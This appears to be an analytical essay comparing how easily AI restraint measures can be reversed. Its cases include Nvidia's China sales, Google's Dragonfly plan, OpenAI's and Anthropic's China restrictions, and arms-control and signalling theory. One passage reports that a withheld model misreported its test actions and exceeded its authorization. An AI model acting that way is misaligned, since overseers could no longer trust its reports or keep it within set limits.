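In the best quarter since its exit, Nvidia's revenue from China was a little over half its earlier level, although the earlier figure also includes gaming chips and other products. China's share of Nvidia's total revenue fell much further because sales elsewhere had grown quickly.

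The recovery then stopped. On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and that its forecast included none. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Why the sales did not come back

American export conditions explain the slow start. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that took effect in January. Officials reviewed each application separately, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and Nvidia could ship to China at most half the volume it shipped to American customers. The government also charged a 25 percent tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China.

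These conditions can't explain the later buildup of chips in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting there by early November because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any chips that arrived there legally already had an American license. Kessler's July testimony also covered Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026), so if the stock came through licensed channels, most of it must have arrived after the testimony.

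The size of the stock is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is only $4,000 a chip, and an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia had evidently not booked most of those chips as sales to China by the end of October, so Beijing's approval alone might have raised its revenue there several times over.

Chinese officials did let several large internet companies obtain about 10,000 chips each, and a press report in July suggested that total approvals might stay below 200,000. Officials wanted companies to use H200s for training models and Chinese processors for inference. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

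Competition from domestic chips is a weaker explanation. Chinese companies still badly want Nvidia's products, which would be unlikely if they had equally good Chinese chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card, the RTX PRO 5500, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*.

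Domestic chips still matter indirectly, because they let Beijing keep Nvidia's chips out without halting the work of its AI companies. Huawei and other Chinese makers gained market share while Nvidia was away, and their products are good enough for much inference. American controls caused Nvidia's exit, but since July 2025 the main obstacle to its return has been Chinese policy, which Huawei's growth has made workable. The evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate of how much each factor contributed.

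Even Nvidia could not predict what the two governments would allow. In August it based its forecast for the next quarter on earning nothing from data center processors in China, but it sold $2.4 billion worth there that quarter.

Nvidia also has less reason to return quickly than it did in 2025. Its total revenue roughly doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion in the quarter to October, with almost no contribution from China. It can't make enough RTX cards, and has told partners that they may receive only 5 to 10 percent of what they asked for. To return in full, it would have to divert production from customers who are already waiting.

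Until recently Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's chips by renting them in data centers abroad. An American rule issued on November 16 is meant to stop this, and Tencent's president said that it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, though Kress expects other buyers to take the chips. Engineers who rent Nvidia chips keep writing software for them, so their companies could easily go back to buying them. If the rule works, these engineers will have to learn to use other chips.

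### Google's attempt to return

Google chose to leave China. It had run a censored search site there, google.cn, since 2006. In January 2010 it disclosed that hackers in China had attacked its systems and tried to read the email of human rights activists. It also said it would no longer censor its results. In March it began sending mainland users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong, which Chinese filters often disrupted. The market research firm Analysys estimated that Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from about 36 percent to 20 percent within a year. The share of Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine, rose from 58 percent to about 75 percent.

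In August 2018 the news site The Intercept revealed that Google was working on Dragonfly, a censored search app for China. The site reported that the app could be ready in six to nine months if Chinese officials approved. So after eight years away, Google was still technically able to restore the service within a year. Its engineers had kept building search engines for the rest of the world and had lost little of the know-how they needed.

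Google needed the Chinese government's approval to launch Dragonfly, but opposition at home ended the project before Beijing had approved it. About 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and Vice President Mike Pence publicly urged the company to drop the app. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly. A company that leaves a country on principle can expect this kind of resistance if it tries to return, because the people who admired its departure will see its return as a betrayal. If an AI developer left a market for safety reasons and later wanted to go back, its own staff might be harder to persuade than the host government.

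Google would also have returned to a different market. Baidu's yearly revenue had grown about nineteenfold between 2009 and 2017. Chinese users had moved from computers to phones and often searched inside apps such as WeChat, where outside search engines can't reach most of the content. Even if Google had restored its service, it might not have regained anything close to its old market share.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions

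OpenAI never officially offered its models in China, but Chinese developers built products on them, using intermediaries and virtual private networks to get access. In June 2024 OpenAI told these developers that from July 9 it would block traffic from unsupported countries to its API, the interface that lets other programs use its models. Within days Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and the start-up Zhipu were offering free usage and help with moving to their own models. Microsoft continued to supply OpenAI's models to eligible business customers in China through its cloud service, so some customers did not have to move.

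In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred any company more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China, wherever the company operates. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore therefore lost access too. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic left voluntarily, but its stated aim was to keep its technology from China's military and from competitors who might copy it, rather than to slow its own work.

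Zhipu responded to Anthropic's ban with another offer to help customers move. Switching was often easy because several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, had designed their services to accept requests in Anthropic's format. A programmer could move a simple product by changing the address, access key and model name.

There seems to be no published survey of how many of these customers would return, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, so some demand had survived the ban, though a laboratory that wants to copy a model is not an ordinary customer. MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, which also suggests that some people still had them. But American models have lost much of their share on OpenRouter, mostly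 because Chinese ones are cheaper, and former customers in China would have the same reason to stay with a domestic supplier.

OpenAI or Anthropic could end its own restrictions in a day by editing a list of countries. But China blocks ChatGPT, and since August 2023 it has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow its censorship rules and, in many cases, register their models with regulators. If either company wanted to return, Chinese officials could keep it out by not approving its application.

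### Why the wait may have no limit

A returning company can't get government approval sooner by hiring more people. In the simplest case, officials consider the request once a year and have a 20 percent chance of approving it each time. The average wait is then five years, but the chance of waiting more than ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent, and there is no maximum wait.

Officials may become less willing to approve as domestic companies grow. If the probability is 20 percent in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance that approval never comes is

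0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.65

The company has some chance of returning every year, but it will probably never return, so its wait has no finite average. Throughout that wait, the work needed to restore its position may take no more than a few weeks of staff time.

The probability can also rise. A government may relent if its companies fall behind or if it wants something in trade negotiations, and Beijing let in some H200s when its companies were short of computing power. But nobody can predict when such a change will happen, so the upper limit is still missing.

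When the company returns, customers must believe that it will stay before they switch back. Let *v* be how much more its product is worth to a customer each month than the present supplier's, *S* the cost of switching, and *h* the chance each month that the company leaves again. The customer can expect about 1/*h* months of service, so switching is worthwhile only if *v*/*h* > *S*. Suppose a customer would gain $50,000 a month and must spend $600,000 to switch. If it puts *h* at 2 percent, it expects to gain $2.5 million and should switch. If it puts *h* at 10 percent, it expects to gain only $500,000 and should keep its present supplier.

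A supplier's first exit raises its customers' estimate of *h*, and a government order, such as the one that suspended Fable 5, can do the same. Meanwhile, *v* shrinks as domestic rivals improve. A price cut raises *v* again, but the supplier has to keep the lower price as long as customers remain nervous.

### Exits that companies did reverse

Nvidia had already returned to China once. In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to the chips Nvidia was selling there, and China's share of Nvidia's data center revenue fell from 20–25 percent to around 5 percent. Nvidia designed the H20 and was shipping it within months. Shilov puts Nvidia's revenue from China at about $2.4 billion to $2.5 billion in early 2024. A year later, reported H20 purchases exceeded $16 billion. Fear of a new ban inflated the later figure, but full-year revenue from China of $17.11 billion was still a strong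 recovery.

In that case the absence was short, Beijing was not blocking the chips, and Chinese customers had years of software written for Nvidia's products. High switching costs helped Nvidia by making those customers prefer to wait. If a longer absence forces them to rewrite their software for Huawei's chips, switching costs will help Huawei keep them. Low switching costs are safer for a company that expects to be away for long, because they make it easier for customers to return.

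OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it within a month. On March 31, 2023, the Italian data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI's handling of personal data, and the company blocked the service in the country. After the authority set out its requirements, OpenAI restored access on April 28 with new privacy notices and an age check. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools for getting around the block increased. Many users apparently never switched to anything else, and Italy had no comparable chatbot of its own.

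Re-entry can succeed in China too, even after a longer absence. The American game company Blizzard took *World of Warcraft* and other games offline there in January 2023, after failing to agree on new terms with its Chinese publisher, NetEase. The two companies announced a new agreement in April 2024, and *World of Warcraft* returned on August 1. NetEase had kept the players' accounts, and no competitor could offer the characters that players had spent years building. AI models have much closer substitutes, so a developer that stayed away for 18 months could not count on its users coming back.

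The governments allowed all three of these returns. Without their permission, loyal customers would have helped little, as the H200s in Hong Kong show. A company that plans to leave temporarily can improve its chances of returning by keeping a local partner, its licenses and its customers' data, and by saying publicly what would bring it back. It can't do much if the government has decided to build up a domestic industry.

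### The profile: permission and sales

The table separates permission to sell from the recovery of sales, and the company is the actor throughout. Where no outcome is known, the entries are judgments.

| Exit | Time to get permission | Recovery of sales | Cost to restore | Third parties that can refuse | Tacit capacity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's AI chips, from April 2025 | Three months from the US for the H20; China still withheld large-scale approval for the H200 in November 2026 | About half the old level in the best quarter, then a new halt | Small next to the revenue at stake | Both governments, customers | Nearly all |
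| Google's search service, from 2010 | None by 2019, when Google gave up | None | A new app, six to nine months from completion in 2018 | Chinese government, users | Nearly all |
| OpenAI's API (2024) and Anthropic's models (2025) | A day for the company's own ban; no upper limit for China's approval | Unknown; months at best | Mostly staff time, plus any discounts | Chinese government, customers, the US government if it uses export controls | Nearly all |

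The know-how entries are high because all four companies continued the same work for customers elsewhere. They mainly lose local resources, such as sales staff and contacts with officials, and a partner in the country can preserve some of these.

Reversal depends on fewer third parties if the US government is the actor, since it can lift its own export controls without anyone else's consent. But it can't make China buy the chips, and almost no sales followed when Washington reversed its decision on the H20 within three months.

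## Can the measures be ranked?

A paused training run can resume within days, while a company that has left a market may wait years for permission to return. Such contrasts suggest an order from most to least reversible: release pause, training pause or cap, construction halt, market exit. The table below tests that order for a large American AI developer that acts alone and voluntarily and keeps its staff by giving them other work. The cap limits the size of training runs but does not restrict research. The construction halt stops work on a half-built data center that has already cost the developer $2 billion. The market exit is from a large country where the government decides who may sell AI.

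The restoration times assume that everyone consents, because a separate column lists the parties that can refuse. The time for the construction halt runs until crews are building at their old pace, and excludes the remaining work, which the developer would have had to do anyway. Costs are in dollars because percentages of a launch budget and of a building's cost are not comparable.

Each entry has a letter showing the type of evidence behind it. O (observed) means that a case in the AI industry supports the entry or at least sets an upper limit. The letter I marks an inference from another industry, and A marks an assumption.

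| Measure | Held for | Time to restore | Cost to restore | Third parties that can refuse | Tacit capacity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | 6 weeks | Days (O) | Under $10 million (A) | US government (O) | Nearly all (O) |
| | 1 year | Days (A) | Under $10 million (A) | US government (A) | Nearly all (A) |
| | 3 years | Days, for an outdated model (A) | Under $10 million (A) | US government (A) | Nearly all (A) |
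| Training pause | 6 weeks | Days (O) | Under $10 million (A) | None (O) | Nearly all (I) |
| | 1 year | One to three months (A) | $10–100 million (A) | None (A) | 61% or more (I) |
| | 3 years | Six months to two years (A) | $100 million–1 billion (A) | None (A) | 23% or more (I) |
| Training cap | 6 weeks | Days (A) | Under $10 million (A) | None (A) | Nearly all (A) |
| | 1 year | Weeks (A) | Under $10 million (A) | None (A) | Nearly all (A) |
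| | 3 years | A few months (A) | $10–100 million (A) | None (A) | Most (A) |
| Construction halt | 6 weeks | Weeks (A) | $10–100 million (A) | None while permits and contracts last (A) | Nearly all (A) |
| | 1 year | Three to six months (A) | $200–700 million (A) | Grid operator, power supplier (O) | Most (A) |
| | 3 years | A year or more (A) | $500 million or more (I) | Grid operator, power supplier, permit offices (A) | Most (A) |
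| Market exit | 6 weeks | Weeks (O) | Under $10 million (A) | Host and US governments, customers (O) | Nearly all (O) |
| | 1 year | About four months (I) | $10–100 million (A) | Host and US governments, customers (O) | Nearly all (O) |
| | 3 years | Six to nine months (I) | $10–100 million (A) | Host and US governments, customers (I) | Nearly all (I) |

Only 11 of the 60 entries rest on cases from the AI industry: eight at six weeks, three at one year and none at three years. All but one of the cost entries are guesses. The inferred entries draw on Lockheed's rate of forgetting, Blizzard's return to China, Google's plan to return there, and the Watts Bar 2 reactor, where engineers judged after two decades that about a quarter of the finished work no longer counted as complete.

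### The expected order, axis by axis

The expected order for time to restore holds fairly well for up to a year but no longer holds after three years. A company that left a market needs only months to bring its product back once the government agrees, because it has kept selling the same product elsewhere. A developer that stopped all large training runs for three years may need longer to rebuild its team.

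Market exit also doesn't fit the ranking on cost. Reversing it costs less than reversing a construction halt at every duration, and after three years it costs less than reversing a training pause, because the developer has no building to repair and no model to retrain.

Market exit still ranks last when the measures are ordered by dependence on third parties, but the training pause now ranks ahead of the release pause. No one outside the company has to approve a restarted training run, whereas the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and could block another release. If the government stopped using export controls in this way, the two pauses would rank equally.

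Ranking the measures by know-how gives the most surprising result. Market exit ties with the release pause for first place, and the training pause comes last after three years. Building crews stay in practice on other sites, so a developer that loses the crew who knew its site can still hire people with the same skills. Specialists in very large training runs have few other places to practice, mostly at competitors.

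### Three ways to order the profiles

One profile dominates another if it is no worse on any axis and better on at least one. This test doesn't require weighting the axes, so anyone who accepts the entries has to accept the result. A measure is better on third parties only if its list leaves out someone on the other measure's list and adds nobody. The next table shows the dominant measure in each pair. It treats the know-how left after a one-year training pause and a one-year construction halt as equal because the ranges overlap.

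| Pair | 6 weeks | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause and training pause | Training pause | Neither | Neither |
| Release pause and construction halt | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Release pause and market exit | Release pause | Release pause | Release pause |
| Training pause and construction halt | Training pause | Training pause | Neither |
| Training pause and market exit | Training pause | Neither | Neither |
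| Construction halt and market exit | Neither | Neither | Neither |

Dominance ranks four of the six pairs of measures at six weeks, two at one year and one at three years. The longer the measures last, the more their weaknesses differ in kind. For example, a three-year training pause leads to lost know-how, while a three-year market exit leaves the developer dependent on a foreign government. Of the three steps in the expected order, only the one from training pause to construction halt has any support, and only for up to a year.

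The cap dominates the full training pause at one and three years, because staff keep experimenting below the limit. It also dominates the construction halt at every duration. A developer that cares about reversibility and wants to stop only its largest runs therefore has good reason to choose a cap.

A weighted sum can rank every pair of measures, but somebody has to choose the weights. The scores below are for one-year measures and run from 0 (no obstacle) to 10 (the worst obstacle). The scores are invented, and so are the two sets of weights. The first set gives 30 percent each to time, cost and third parties, and 10 percent to know-how. The second gives 60 percent to third parties, 15 percent each to time and cost, and 10 percent to know-how.

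| Measure | Time | Cost | Third parties | Know-how | Sum, first weights | Sum, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Release pause | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.60 | 2.20 |
| Training pause | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.10 | 1.20 |
| Market exit | 5 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 5.20 | 6.70 |
| Construction halt | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 5.70 | 5.25 |

With the first weights, leaving a market is easier to reverse than halting construction. The second weights reverse that order, and also the order of the release pause and the training pause. If know-how keeps its 10 percent and time and cost share the rest equally, market exit and the construction halt switch order when third parties get about 38 percent of the weight. A developer might reasonably give third parties more weight than that if it has plenty of cash, and less if it is short of cash.

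The sum has a worse defect than arbitrary weights, because it lets a low cost offset a government's refusal, even though a low cost doesn't help a developer that can't get permission. It also counts some obstacles twice, because the axes overlap.

Ranking by the worst axis alone avoids the first of these problems. The cap's worst score is 2, the release pause and the training pause tie at 3, the construction halt scores 8 and market exit scores 9. This is close to the expected order, which suggests that people who find that order natural are thinking of each measure's biggest obstacle. The method suits a developer that a single failure could ruin. But it ignores all the smaller obstacles, and the order of the last two measures depends on a one-point difference between invented scores for two unlike things, a large repair bill and a foreign government's veto.

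### Design and label

The scores also depend on how a developer or government designs each measure. The government's suspension of Fable 5 set no limit on how long Anthropic might have to wait for it to be lifted, whereas a voluntary pause of the same model would have taken days to reverse at worst. That difference is larger than any between a voluntary release pause and a voluntary training pause of the same length.

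Even the name journalists give a measure can mislead readers about how reversible it is. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, calls OpenAI's September decision a cancellation. Mediafax, relaying a Reuters report in *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, describes the launch as abandoned and adds that OpenAI gave no new date. Both words sound final, but OpenAI could presumably still release the model as easily as if it had announced a pause. OpenAI's own standard keeps the model off the market. According to Mediafax, the model did not always report accurately what it had done in tests, and it fell short on staying within its authorization.

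Caps vary just as much. A laboratory concerned only with its own recovery would want data center construction to continue under a cap, because extra chips help it make up lost time. In an agreement between rivals, those chips also help a cheater. In Gan's model, both countries would keep the example agreement until month 18.9 if computing power doubles every six months, but only until month 10.9 if it doubles every three. Continued construction makes a cap easier to reverse, but the cap may not last as long.

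Reversing a construction halt can cost almost nothing, or more than the original estimate for finishing the project. Microsoft's Ohio projects, which were mostly plans, were close to the low end, and the Watts Bar 2 reactor, which was mostly built, was at the high end. A developer could call both paused projects, but the cost of reversing the Ohio halt is much closer to that of reversing a release pause than to that of restarting the reactor.

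### The ranking for a nation

If a single laboratory stops its work, restarting may be slow and expensive for the laboratory, but its country may have little to restore because other firms can take up the work. When a government assesses how reversible its own position is, it should therefore ignore most measures by single firms, unless one firm is far ahead of the rest.

The ranking changes again if the government imposes a measure on every firm. Reversing a release pause then involves no third party, because the only one was the government, whose permission was needed. During a construction halt, the government can keep building permits and places in the grid queue valid, and construction crews keep their skills by working on factories and hospitals. A national construction halt is therefore easier to reverse than a halt by one laboratory, though turbine makers may have sold their output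 abroad in the meantime.

A national training pause is harder to reverse than a single laboratory's, because no domestic firm keeps practising the skills. If the government also restricted research, the training pause could easily rank below the construction halt. Market exit, which for a government means export controls, stays near the bottom because foreign customers may not come back.

Foreign rivals can also overturn a domestic ranking, as Gan shows for a different quality, the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model, a risk ceiling slows development whenever the estimated monthly risk gets too high, and a lag makes researchers use an AI model from some months earlier. If the leading country had no rival, the ceiling would lower its probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the lag would lower it to 68 percent. With a rival, the ceiling raises the global probability from 80 to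 97 percent, and the lag raises it to 87 percent.

The rules do harm there because they slow the leader late, when its models are most dangerous, which gives the rival time to catch up. A rule that fixes research at 5 percent of computing power and safety at 25 percent lowers the global figure to 41 percent. The percentages come from a scenario with assumed risks, and they depend on the danger ending once either country reaches the final milestone. Still, the example shows that a ranking for one country acting alone can be wrong once a rival responds.

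### What the ranking is for

A laboratory choosing a restraint measure to adopt before others do would favor the most reversible ones, because it wants to be able to undo the measure if nobody follows. Rivals and negotiators may prefer the least reversible measures, since a promise that the laboratory can withdraw next week offers little protection.

Arms control has the same conflict. Rodgers and Williams (2023) observe in *The Irreversibility Paradox* that states want lasting agreements but are reluctant to give up the ability to respond if the world changes. The usual compromise is a withdrawal clause. Treaties on subjects as different as nuclear tests and biological weapons use almost the same wording, which allows a party to leave if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea invoked such a clause in 2003 to leave the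 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States used similar clauses to leave two missile treaties.

Rodgers and Williams studied six agreements and conclude that flexible ones last longer, because legislatures are more willing to approve an agreement that their country can leave and because a flexible agreement can adapt when circumstances change. The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles included a withdrawal clause partly because Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, urged President Reagan to insist on one.

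The cases support this conclusion only weakly. Nearly every arms control treaty has a withdrawal clause, so the clause can't explain why some lasted and others didn't. A treaty can also stay in force for decades because it is easy to break. By the study's count, only the Biological Weapons Convention was still working fairly well in 2023, but it is highly flexible and has no formal verification, and the Soviet Union violated it from the start by running a large weapons program.

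The least reversible of the six agreements did not last either. It required the United States and Russia each to dispose of 34 tons of weapons-grade plutonium by turning it into reactor fuel. After the cost of the American fuel plant soared, the United States decided to dilute its plutonium and bury it instead. Russia objected that somebody could dig the plutonium up again and suspended the agreement, accusing the United States of not meeting its obligations. Apparently, a dispute over whether a step is irreversible enough can help end an agreement even when both sides accept its aim.

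In an interview with Rodgers and Williams, the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig offered another explanation of why some restraint endures. Countries stopped making plutonium for weapons, he said, and have not resumed because they don't need any more. If he is right, the lack of demand mattered more than how easily the plants could be restarted. Demand for better AI models, by contrast, is strong, so a measure that developers can easily lift will be under constant pressure.

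### Ford's case for reversibility

Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, thinks the disarmament community is wrong to treat irreversibility as a goal. In *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* (2024), he agrees that no disarmament is truly irreversible, but questions whether permanent disarmament would be good even if it were possible. He thinks a state would be foolish to give up the option of rearming if it might face a threat to its existence that it could deter in no other way.

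His best evidence is from the 1990s, when the United States cut its arsenal after the Cold War. It took thousands of weapons apart but kept others in storage as insurance. Ford argues that without this reserve it would have cut its deployed weapons more slowly and might have ended the cuts sooner. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that keeps its checkpoints and its training team can risk stopping earlier than one that would lose both.

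Ford also sees danger in losing the ability to rebuild. The United States let its weapons factories shrink so far that it can't quickly build many new warheads, and he fears that this encourages Russia and China to expand their arsenals. Nobody can observe what the United States would have done without its reserve, or what Russia and China would have done if the American factories had stayed open. The claim about the reserve is more convincing, because officials at the time described the reserve as a hedge that made the cuts acceptable.

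Scholars on the other side want to make rearmament as hard as possible. Ritchie, writing a year before Ford, treats total irreversibility as what Immanuel Kant called a regulative ideal, a standard that people can approach but never attain, which answers the objection that nobody should demand the impossible. He adds that governments have to keep funding a weapons program, training recruits and repairing equipment for it to survive, so a state that keeps the option of rearming also keeps the organizations that may one day argue for rearming.

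Retained capacity can also make a crisis worse. If several states can rearm quickly, a sign that one is starting may make them all rush to finish first. Ford doubts that mutual rearmament could keep a disarmed world stable, although he cites the idea to show that some supporters of disarmament have wanted reversibility. An agreement among AI laboratories could fail the same way. If every laboratory can restart within days, a false rumor that one has restarted could end the agreement in a week.

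The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ford asks what would persuade a state to begin cutting, and Ritchie asks what would keep it from going back once it had finished. It is consistent to want early steps that are easy to reverse and later ones that are harder, provided trust grows in between. Ford's question is more pressing for AI, where restraint has barely begun.

### What a reversible step tells a rival

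When a laboratory pauses, a rival has to decide whether the pause is sincere. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguishes two ways for a government to make its intentions believable, which he calls sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs when it spends money that it won't get back whatever it does next, for instance by mobilizing troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, for instance by making a public promise that voters will punish it for breaking.

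Cost to restore works like a tied-hands signal, because a developer pays it only if it resumes. Suppose a developer plans to pause, wait for its rival to slow down and then restart. It would gain $500 million from the rival's delay, but pausing would cost $50 million and restarting $5 million. The plan would earn $445 million, so a dishonest developer would pause as readily as an honest one, and the rival would learn almost nothing from the pause. If restarting cost $500 million, the plan would lose $50 million. That cost would deter an honest developer much less, because it doesn't plan to restart.

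Easily reversible steps send a weak signal because they risk little and almost anyone would take them. Halting a half-built data center sends a stronger one because it combines both of Fearon's mechanisms: some work spoils whether or not the developer resumes, and the developer pays for repairs only if it does. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, makes a similar point about mobilization, which costs money immediately and also improves a country's chances if war comes.

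However, a step can be expensive while it lasts and still be easy to end. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls such expenses installment costs and gives the example of the yearly upkeep of an American nuclear base abroad. For an AI developer, the installment cost is the holding cost. If the pause in the example costs $100 million a month and the rival waits six months before slowing down, the trick costs $605 million and gains only $500 million. The dishonest developer would give up the trick, even though restarting is still cheap.

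Holding costs show only that a developer was willing to pay until now. Quek acknowledges that installment costs may need the support of tied hands if the sender can stop paying. The rival must also be able to see that the pause is still in force, but OpenAI resumed training three weeks before it said so. In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when the costs were high, so a brief pause that costs a rich company little would probably not convince anyone.

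Patell and Guest (2026) are more pessimistic in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They use "restraint" to mean a promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, but their argument also applies to pauses. A country that expects to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals will pay almost any sum to keep them calm until then. An aggressive country has more to gain from seeming harmless than a peaceful one does, so it will match whatever the peaceful country spends. Leaders and their intentions may also change.

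Their argument is strong against signals that cost only money. But if a rival keeps working during a pause, the paused laboratory loses part of its lead even if it restarts smoothly, and money doesn't buy that back. The rival doesn't have to trust the laboratory's intentions, because the advantage it feared has already shrunk. A release pause offers much less of this reassurance, since the laboratory can keep improving its models in private.

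One of the more promising costly signals that Patell and Guest consider is a deposit that a country gets back if it keeps its word. In Quek's experiments, such signals were the only ones that gained credibility even at low cost. In the example above, a developer could place $600 million with a neutral party and lose it by restarting before an agreed date. The pause would still be technically easy to reverse, but restarting early would no longer be profitable.

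The terms could also return the deposit early if a rival breaks the agreement first. The developer could then restart quickly if the rival cheated, but would lose heavily if it restarted because it had changed its mind. Patell and Guest note that such deposits have little precedent between states, and a very large prize could still outweigh them. Someone would have to decide whether the rival had cheated, and both sides would have to accept that decision, so restarting would depend on another third party.
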